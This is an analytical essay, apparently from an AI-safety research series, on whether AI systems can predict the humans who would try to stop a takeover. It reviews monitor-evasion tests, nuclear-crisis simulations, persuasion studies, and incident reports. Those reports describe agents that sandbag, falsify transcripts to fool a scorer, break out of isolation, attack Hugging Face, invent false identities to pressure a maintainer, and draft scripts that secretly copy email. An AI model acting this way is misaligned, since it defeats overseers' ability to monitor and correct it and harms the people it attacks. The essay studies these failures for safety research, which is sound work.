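The main reason to doubt that planning and prediction are separate skills is that, in a world full of people, the result of almost any step depends on how somebody reacts to it. A plan that ignores those reactions is a bad plan, however far ahead it extends. For example, a good planner would want to choose steps that people are unlikely to notice, but it can only do that if it knows what people are watching.

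The two skills also help each other in game-playing programs. KataGo is trained to predict its opponent's next move, one of several extra tasks that help it learn faster. Because people plan, a program may predict them better if it can plan too. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program that combined imitating people with search predicted human moves at least as accurately as one that only imitated them, and played much better.

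Both skills might therefore improve together as AI systems become more generally capable. Unlike DORA, language models start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, including histories of wars, police investigations and political crises, so they may never have had DORA's problem. On this view, an AI able to plan a takeover would very probably understand how people might try to stop it.

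This is a strong argument against imagining an AI that plans very well but understands people very badly. But prediction can still be the part of planning that fails. If a plan depends on ten human reactions and the AI has a 90% chance of predicting each correctly, it has only about a 35% chance of getting them all right. Longer plans rely on more predictions, so an AI that plans far ahead needs to predict people more accurately than one that plans a step at a time.

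One skill can also remain weaker than the other when both improve together. In the ten-step example, the AI starts with a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step and a 10% chance of meeting a response it hasn't anticipated. If general progress halves both, its chance of success rises from 28% to 54%, and halving them again raises it to 74%. The AI is now much more dangerous, but unexpected responses are still five times as likely as mistakes to end the plan, so prediction is still the skill that most limits it.

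Progress is also likely to be uneven, because developers can give an AI millions of programming problems and automatically check its answers, but they have no comparable supply of government responses to a hostile AI.

The Diplomacy results are good evidence that predicting opponents and planning far ahead are partly separate skills, but those programs learned in unusually narrow ways. The two skills are probably much more closely linked in general-purpose AI systems. How closely may depend on how a model is trained after it has learned from human writing. A language model trained for long periods on tasks without human opponents might drift away from what it learned about people, as one of the Diplomacy programs did, or its much broader knowledge of people might prevent this. Finding out would require testing such models.

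## How well do current AI systems predict their opponents?

METR came close to running such a test for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Between mid-February and mid-March, METR tested the four companies' internal models, read the models' raw written reasoning, and learned how the companies' staff used and monitored AI. It assessed whole companies because the danger from a rogue deployment depends on a company's security as well as its models.

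METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents did significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or modeling adversaries than on software projects where progress was easy to check. They completed software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public information and what the companies told it. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, so not all of them involved an opponent.

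These weaknesses are the main reason METR thought any rogue deployment would not be highly robust. It judged that the agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR seems to have inferred this from how the agents performed elsewhere, since it mentions no exercise in its summary of the evidence in which a company's staff searched for an agent.

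The clearest test of adversary modeling came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. He put together 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring. 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones.

The test had only 32 strategies, so a model that guessed every time would get between 11 and 21 right about 95% of the time. A model that could correctly judge 60% of such strategies would average about 19, so its score might easily look like guessing. The result is good evidence that the models were not experts at judging strategies, but weaker evidence that they had no skill.

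Agents that tried to avoid notice also made obvious mistakes. Their excuses were incoherent, and some of their attempts at concealment drew more attention. They were sometimes better at predicting the person marking their work. One agent that had obtained the answers to its test reasoned that a perfect score might make its operator suspicious, and deliberately did worse. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that training on human ratings teaches AI systems about the people who rate them.

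A model that became better at predicting its overseers might also write its predictions where they could find them, because on hard tasks the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language, which a company can read. Rein fooled or disabled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes.

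But the weakness might not be specific to opponents. METR found that agents were much worse at tasks where they could not make many small attempts and quickly see whether each one had worked. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs, although nobody was trying to stop it. METR's finding is therefore consistent with the claim that adversary modeling is the skill AI systems lack most, but it could also reflect a general weakness in strategic judgment.

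METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but does not seem to have published a repeat by late November. Its reviews that autumn covered only Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

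The finding about adversaries is therefore at least eight months old. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the capabilities important for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so newer models may well do better on Rein's test.

### One opponent

An AI might have to predict one person, a population, or an institution that is investigating it. A population is often the easiest to predict, because only its average behavior matters and individual differences tend to cancel out. A single opponent can behave very differently from the average. The people in an investigating institution share what they learn and change what they are looking for, so a correct prediction about it may be wrong within days.

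*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how well language models predict a single opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its own intended move, and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to predict the other's move rather than wait to react to it.

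Payne gave each move a score that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were wrong by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. To judge these errors, we would need to compare them with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move. But the models' written descriptions of each other largely matched how they behaved.

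The models predicted their opponents much less accurately in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four it played against the other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight, but its opponents kept expecting restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. Claude took this as a sign that its resolve might be weakening, and forecast only a demonstration of nuclear force. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full strategic strike and won.

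In another game, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but still forecast a milder move and lost. The defeat was partly bad luck, because one of the simulation's random accidents turned GPT-5.2's final move into all-out nuclear war. But GPT-5.2's chosen move was already more extreme than Gemini's forecast.

Claude's opponents also failed to adjust to a pattern they had on record. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 60% to 70% of its more aggressive moves went beyond its announcements. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to Claude's poor judgment of itself, while Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy.

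An AI planning a takeover could make the same mistake about people that Claude made about GPT-5.2 if it expected governments to stay restrained when facing permanent defeat because they had been restrained over small incidents.

Payne's experiment is only indirect evidence of how well AI systems predict people, because the models played only against other AI systems. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might have caused the change. The sample was small, at a dozen games, and two of the three models were not their developers' strongest even at the time. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which language models playing out a crisis between the United States and China could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The models in his experiment could, which suggests progress, although the two experiments were too different to compare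 directly.

### Many strangers

AI systems are already very good at influencing large numbers of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three, AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers. In the fourth, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the professionals.

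Most of this advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

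The researchers had also told the AI systems to persuade people by giving them information, because earlier work had found this most effective. A persuader who gives everyone many facts does not need to predict how each person will react. But the slowed-down AI systems matched some of the world's best debaters, so they must have been at least competent at dealing with people.

Persuading an average stranger is much easier than persuading the particular people a plan depends on. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. That rate would be very useful to a political campaign. But if a plan needed five particular opponents to change their minds, and each had an independent 48% chance of doing so, all five would change their minds only about 2.5%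 of the time, and any who didn't might warn the others.

The participants were also paid volunteers with little to lose by changing their minds. Officials overseeing a dangerous AI would have more reason to be suspicious, and they could tell each other what the AI had said. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Agent-5, the AI in *AI 2027* that makes officials depend on its advice, would therefore have to keep talking to those officials to maintain its influence.

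Forecasting tournaments test prediction more directly. Entrants give probabilities for events such as election results, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, ahead of hundreds of human forecasters. This suggests AI systems can predict a good deal about how governments and electorates behave.

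But the governments that a tournament forecaster makes predictions about are not trying to surprise it, and they will not change their plans because of what it does. An AI attempting a takeover would have to predict how people would respond to its own actions, some of which would have no precedent.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several false identities, and used them to press the project's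 maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer rejected it.

The agent based its approach on a guess that the maintainer would give way if enough people seemed to want the change. That is a reasonable guess about maintainers in general, but this one did not give way. The agent did understand that it had aroused suspicion, and when someone challenged it in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. AISI says that people's vigilance only narrowly stopped several of the attempts, so a less careful maintainer might have approved the code.

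The agent did worse at anticipating AISI. A step it took to get around a restriction on the project's website set off an alert at AISI, whose staff stopped every run within an hour. Either the agent did not consider who else might notice, or it did not expect anyone to care.

The agent may have had no reason to worry about an investigation. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and an agent that thought they were characters in an exercise would not expect them to call for help. AISI had also set up some of the tasks incorrectly, so in those runs the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond its instructions. However, agents sometimes went beyond their instructions even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

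Agents were better at anticipating one another than at anticipating people. One agent left public offers of help for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Many of the agents were copies of the same model, which probably made them easier to predict.

### Who the AI had to predict

| Evidence | Whom the AI had to predict | Could they respond to the AI? | Result |
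|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of 32 strategies | An institution's monitoring system | No, the questions described fixed strategies | Near chance |
| Payne's crises | One opponent, which was another AI | Yes, every turn | Often accurate, but badly wrong in some games with deadlines |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations | A population of strangers | Yes, but they had little reason for suspicion | AI systems persuaded more people than experts did |
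| Forecasting tournaments | Governments, firms and the public | No | A high ranking for at least one AI system |
| AISI's runs | One maintainer, and AISI's own staff | Yes | The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped the runs |

None of these studies tested whether an AI could keep up with an institution that knew about it and was changing its plans in response. Rein's test came closest, but the models only had to judge a list of strategies. AISI's agents faced a real institution, but its staff shut them down too quickly for them to respond, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted for days.

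The successes and failures are therefore compatible. An AI could know enough about what people usually think to raise money or forecast an election, but have little idea what a particular security team would do after finding something strange in its logs. That team's decisions might depend on a conversation nobody wrote down.

### Inability, effort or elicitation

Models might score low on these tests even if they have the skill. They might not use it, or the researchers might have failed to bring it out, a problem called poor *elicitation*. For example, a model might do badly because its instructions were confusing or it lacked a tool it would have in real use.

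The best evidence that models are unable to predict their opponents is that some failed even when researchers directed their attention to the opponent. Payne's models had to write down a forecast every turn, and Gemini lost to a danger it had already mentioned. Rein guided models closely through one part of his attempt to get past Anthropic's monitoring, and they still did badly. Inability would also fit METR's observation about feedback, because a model has few chances to learn from its mistakes about a company's investigators.

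Models might also predict poorly because they aren't trying. Developers train them not to help with sabotage, so a model might give little thought to a question about defeating a company's defences. It might also do badly on purpose to seem harmless, which researchers call *sandbagging*. But the agents METR studied often cheated on hard tasks to look more successful than they were. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power, so it had little evidence of the kind of motive that would make a model hide its abilities.

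Rein's test could have caught a model that was deliberately underperforming by always giving the wrong answer. Such a model would have scored close to zero, which would have revealed that it knew which strategies worked. A more careful model could have hidden its knowledge by answering at random, but only if it kept that decision out of the written reasoning that METR could read.

Poor elicitation is harder to rule out, especially if the models lacked information. Rein thought models could exploit many of the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring fairly easily if they had the right knowledge. A model might be very good at predicting people and still not know which defenses they have in place.

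Researchers could test this by giving a model a full description of a company's defences and seeing whether its score rose. They could also give the description and the same questions to human security experts who had never worked there. If the experts did well and the model still seemed to be guessing, the model probably lacks the ability. The test would have to be much larger, because researchers would need about 200 strategies to have an 80% chance of telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

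How long this weakness will protect companies depends partly on whether models lack skill or information. If they lack the skill, rogue deployments may not become much harder to find until developers discover new ways of training models. If they mainly lack information, an agent that works inside a company for months could pick it up from ordinary documents and conversations, without any improvement in the model.

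## What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face understand about the people who could stop them?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left long records of their reasoning. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied those records at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes whom the agents tried to fool and how little they considered anyone else.

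### How a test led to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not lead to the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

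OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages in a service that all the agents used to download software. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

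The agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check the transcript of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

The attack grew out of that search. Some agents hoped Hugging Face would have clues about the scorer, and one found login credentials that the site's users had accidentally exposed online. On 11 July hundreds of agents turned to breaking into the company's systems, and about 700 took part in all.

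Until the investigation, observers including Platformer believed the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

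### What OpenAI noticed

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the download service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | Staff investigated, found the break-in and rebuilt the service |
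| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Still had a foothold in OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert led OpenAI to discover that its agents were the attackers |

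Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In June, staff had traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the download service as a message board. But the people in charge of incident response in early July did not realise how important the messages were.

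OpenAI might easily have taken longer to find out. As 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out, the alert on 19 July came from a separate test, in which other agents found keys that the attacking agents had left behind.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI greatly expanded that monitoring after studying this attack, so this attack is not a fair test of whether the monitoring would catch a different one.

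### Deceiving a reader who did not exist

OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

The agents took the imaginary check seriously. If an agent had seen its flag by cheating, the others called it "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the evidence in its transcript. They warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. One agent coordinated much of the work, and more than 15% of the hundreds of assignments it sent were about tampering with transcripts. The investigators studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified records in at least 96. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests.

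The mistake was understandable, because the agents' instructions said they would fail if they used any other method, and they had no reason to suspect that the threat was empty. It was also hard to correct, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information about the scorer for the others. These experiments showed them part of how OpenAI ran the scorer, but there is no sign that they learned it would not read their transcripts.

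The agents probably wouldn't have attacked if they had understood their opponent better, since agents that knew they could pass would have had little reason to look for clues. They did more damage because they misjudged the other side, like the AI in Goldstein's model that starts a war because it overestimates its chances.

They also misjudged what their imaginary scorer would see. A scorer that read whole transcripts would have seen the agents' written reasoning, where they planned the deception in detail. Yet a search of the transcripts found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning from the scorer. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training might explain this, because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning. The agents may have learned that scorers ignore it, but a human investigator would be very likely to read it.

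### Security checks and the people behind them

The agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues call this reasoning "myopic", because in the examples they saw, the agents thought about a check only when it was about to block their next step.

This overlooks much of the purpose of security checks, which can alert people to an intruder even when they fail to stop it. An agent that thinks only about getting past a check will not consider whom it might alert. OpenAI's investigations of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all began with automated alerts.

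The agents seldom thought about being caught by people. A search of all the transcripts found only a few weak examples. Some agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. One that wanted access to a private dataset chose to request it from an account that looked well established. Another did predict a countermeasure. It considered keeping a method to itself because, if its fellow agents rushed to use it, someone might fix the weakness it relied on.

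Most of the agents showed no such caution. On 4 July, agents used the download service so heavily that it stopped working, which brought in OpenAI's investigators a week before the main attack. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face could not read about this outage on the message board, because OpenAI had erased the old messages when it rebuilt the service. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, so their evidence doesn't show whether the earlier agents expected the outage.

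When Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July, some of the agents still running noticed that they had lost access. One thought the service was probably overloaded or down for maintenance, and decided to wait for it to recover. Another realised that its credential was no longer valid and said so on the message board. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, neither considers that Hugging Face might have discovered the attack. The error the first agent received often does mean that a service is overloaded, but after two days of breaking into a company's systems, the agent should have suspected that somebody had noticed.

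The agents also rarely considered warning a person about what was going on. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it, and none gave a warning. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face but noted that it had no user to tell.

### An email that nobody sent

One agent found that it could send email from someone else's system. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to politely explain its research and ask for access, but first it asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would probably be unwanted contact or "social engineering" (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent obeyed.

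Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. It was apparently willing to use other people's passwords but not to email a stranger under false pretences. The reasons it gave were about what was acceptable, and it did not discuss whether the owner would believe the email or report it.

This makes the agents' inexperience with people harder to interpret. If they refrained from manipulating anyone because they thought it was wrong, their behaviour is weak evidence of how well they could have done it. Other companies cannot count on their agents to refrain, because AISI's Mythos 5 agent showed no such restraint when it invented false identities to pressure a software maintainer.

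The agents also rarely showed this kind of restraint. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but nearly all carried on. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had gained. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

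### How reliable are these findings?

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes, some of which took the investigators a long time to catch. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

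GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. They did not catch it lying, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The searches could have missed rare cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a search had a 50% chance of finding each agent that reasoned seriously about deceiving people. If three agents had done so, the search would miss all of them about 12% of the time. If 13 had, or 1% of the transcripts, it would miss all of them about once in 8,000 attempts. The investigation is therefore good evidence that such reasoning was uncommon, but not that it never happened. This calculation assumes that the search's errors are independent, but a search that could not recognise subtle deception might miss every case. An agent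 could also hide something without writing about it.

The finding about security checks rests on less evidence. It comes mainly from an earlier search of about 285 transcripts, which covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators later searched the full set but did not have time to study most of the results.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. They could not question the research model that did most of the hacking, and their remit excluded the agents' further break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many other passages. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from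 inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

The two reports also seem to differ on how well the tampering worked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The reports may be describing different logs.

### Unable to hide, or not trying?

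The agents gave almost no thought to who might be watching, even though anyone at OpenAI who opened their message board could have read most of it. Yet in four days they built something like a research organisation. They divided up the work, passed unfinished projects to agents with more time left, and made rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically. This looks like evidence that AI systems have become good at working together before becoming good at predicting opponents.

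But these agents, like AISI's, were mostly copies of one model working on similar tasks. They often understood messages that would have baffled an outsider. They also made bad predictions about things other than opponents. Several confidently forecast when their computers would next restart, based on very little evidence. One persuaded others to speed up their plans before a wave of restarts that did not happen. As in METR's tests earlier in the year, poor adversary modeling may have been part of a more general weakness in judgment.

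The agents may also have ignored people because people did not seem to matter. They wanted a passing score from an automated scorer and believed that only the scorer could deny it to them. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. If the agents ignored people for this reason, the attack doesn't show how well they could hide from people if they tried.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, favours this explanation. She thinks the agents were not trying very hard to hide, and could easily have been stealthier if they had been concerned about human investigators rather than the scorer. She therefore doubts that people will get such a clear warning next time.

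There is a good case for her view. The techniques the agents developed to deceive the scorer also altered records that people might read. Some simple precautions, such as sending fewer messages and not describing the plan in plain words, would have required little insight into human behaviour. At least one agent foresaw that attracting attention might lead to a response.

But "easily" is probably too strong. Hundreds of the agents spent days trying to understand one opponent, the scorer, and were still wrong about the most important fact. They experimented on it, which was fairly safe because the scorer would not become suspicious, but similar experiments on a security team would have alerted it. In METR's earlier test, models asked directly to judge ways of getting past Anthropic's monitoring scored near chance, which is also evidence against Cotra's view.

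The group's size would also have made it hard to stay hidden. If each of 700 agents had only a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of exposing the whole group, and those chances were independent, the group would stay hidden only about 3% of the time. These agents were not disciplined enough to get the risk that low. Some ignored requests to hold off, and one announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A small group that cared about secrecy could probably have hidden much better, but 700 agents would have struggled to hide for long from a company that was looking for them.

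Ignoring people did the agents little harm because the defenders were slow to respond. Less than 13 hours after the agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, they had administrator-level access to several of its systems. Most of the agents on the message board stopped running early on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Something outside the agents' control probably ended those runs, though the investigators could not find out what. Hugging Face did not shut out the remaining agents until the following day. Failing to predict the human response delayed the agents far less than their mistake about the scorer did.

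An experiment could help separate the agents' ability to hide cheating from their motive to hide it. Researchers could give similar agents impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, telling some that a person would review their work and others that only a program would. If the agents expecting a person hid their cheating from human reviewers much better than the others did, that would support Cotra's view. If they tried to hide it and still made obvious mistakes, the agents in July probably lacked the skill as well as the motive.

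## If AI systems lacked this skill, what warning signs would we see?

*Part 2* of an essay series on AI intruders quotes OpenAI calling the July attack "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". A *warning shot* is a visible, non-catastrophic incident that shows people a danger before it is too late to act. AI systems that stay bad at predicting people won't necessarily cause more such incidents. They could do nothing at all, or cause trouble that reveals little about whether they would ever seek power.

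### One weakness, three patterns

An AI that overrates its chances will attempt a takeover early and fail where people can see it. It might wrongly take a company's silence after one alert as a sign that nobody was watching. Carlsmith says one possible reason for an AI to scheme is a false belief that scheming would serve its goals.

Early failures could be common even if most AI systems judged people well. Suppose 50 hostile systems each have a 2% chance per year of badly overrating their strength (both figures are invented). If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake in a given year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The first takeover attempt people saw would probably come from one of the worst judges, so it would be a poor guide to what the other systems could do.

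An AI that knows it predicts people badly has good reason to wait. If it can't tell a real opportunity from a trap, its safest policy is to treat every opportunity as a trap. Its developers would see the same good behaviour they would see before Bostrom's treacherous turn, although this AI might have no plan beyond staying out of trouble.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI might behave well long after its release because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk, then change course if other misaligned systems had badly disrupted civilisation. A clumsy AI's failed takeover attempt could cause that disruption. The cautious AI would then need less insight into its opponents, because they would be busy dealing with the damage.

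An AI pursuing a narrow task may overreach without planning to gain power, as the July agents did. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article relaying a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes a similar case from October 2026. The research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the benchmark, and some posed as its staff.

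Epoch noticed and set up a hotline on which agents could write to its employees. Within three hours, the agents had sent 487 messages on the hotline and more than 36,000 requests to a test page Epoch had prepared. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Yet the agents had made their activity obvious to the people who could stop them. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

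Some incidents don't clearly fit any of these patterns. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but isn't sure. The record would look much the same whether the agent had abandoned the plan or was waiting for a better time to carry it out.

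### What a quiet year would tell us

Since a hostile AI might fail openly or wait quietly, a year without a failed takeover attempt is harder to interpret than it looks. Consider three possibilities about the most capable AI systems. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each after a quiet year:

new probability = old probability × chance of a quiet year if it is true ÷ overall chance of a quiet year

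All the starting figures in the table are invented.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a year without a failed attempt | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile aim | 60% | 1 | 79% |
| Hostile and overconfident | 30% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Hostile and skilled at predicting people | 10% | 0.95 | 13% |

The overall chance of a quiet year is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.755. A quiet year therefore raises the probability of a skilled hostile AI slightly, from 10% to 0.095 / 0.755, or about 13%, because such an AI would probably have stayed quiet.

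The quiet year is still good news, because it lowers the total probability of a hostile AI from 40% to about 21%. A second quiet year would lower it to about 15%. But the hostile AI, if there is one, becomes more likely to be the skilled kind. That chance rises from 25% at the start to 61% after one quiet year and 88% after two. Defences built to catch clumsy attempts would then be poorly matched to the hostile AI that people were most likely to face.

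An AI that was bad at anticipating coordinated human countermeasures, and knew it, would show as few warning signs as a skilled one, so we couldn't tell them apart. The difference matters because the unskilled AI might be easy to stop if it ever attempted a takeover, and the skilled one might not.

Narrow overreach also makes incidents harder to interpret. In the table, a failed attempt would prove that the AI was hostile. Suppose instead that systems with no hostile aim cause something that looks like a failed takeover attempt in 30% of years. After such an incident, there would be about a 42% chance that the systems have no hostile aim and about a 56% chance that they are hostile and overconfident. People could reasonably disagree about what they had seen, and companies would have an obvious reason to prefer the innocent explanation.

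### Would people heed a warning?

Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to misbehave more often where people will notice and correct them, because more strategic systems are better at anticipating correction. He would rather see such failures early, when they are easier to control and leave more time for research. But he gives several reasons why early failures might not be enough.

People may recognise a problem without solving it. If developers punish a model for lying, it may learn from the punishments which lies they can detect, and avoid only those. Correction could therefore turn an overconfident AI into a skilled one, and the incidents would stop without the AI becoming more honest. Carlsmith also expects that some companies would carry on even if everyone knew their systems were unsafe, because they thought the risk was small or wanted the profits.

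In a footnote, he raises the possibility that the clumsy stage hardly exists. An AI's understanding of the benefits of power may be closely related to its understanding of the danger of getting caught. If so, an AI might learn both almost together, and people would have very little time to see it fail.

The July attack is weak evidence against this. The agents involved understood very well how useful passwords, computers and allies could be, but they seldom considered that people might catch them, perhaps because they had no reason to.

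In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would let people prevent a takeover. The obvious reply is that people could unite just as quickly.

The reply is convincing about an unmistakable attack, since a clumsy AI that attacked openly would probably unite people against it. It is much less convincing about the preparations. People would then have only scattered, puzzling incidents to go on and would disagree about what they meant, so a clumsy AI might divide them.

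Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy takeover attempt, so any visible disaster would come from a much weaker system. People might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a weapon, for example, companies could argue that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

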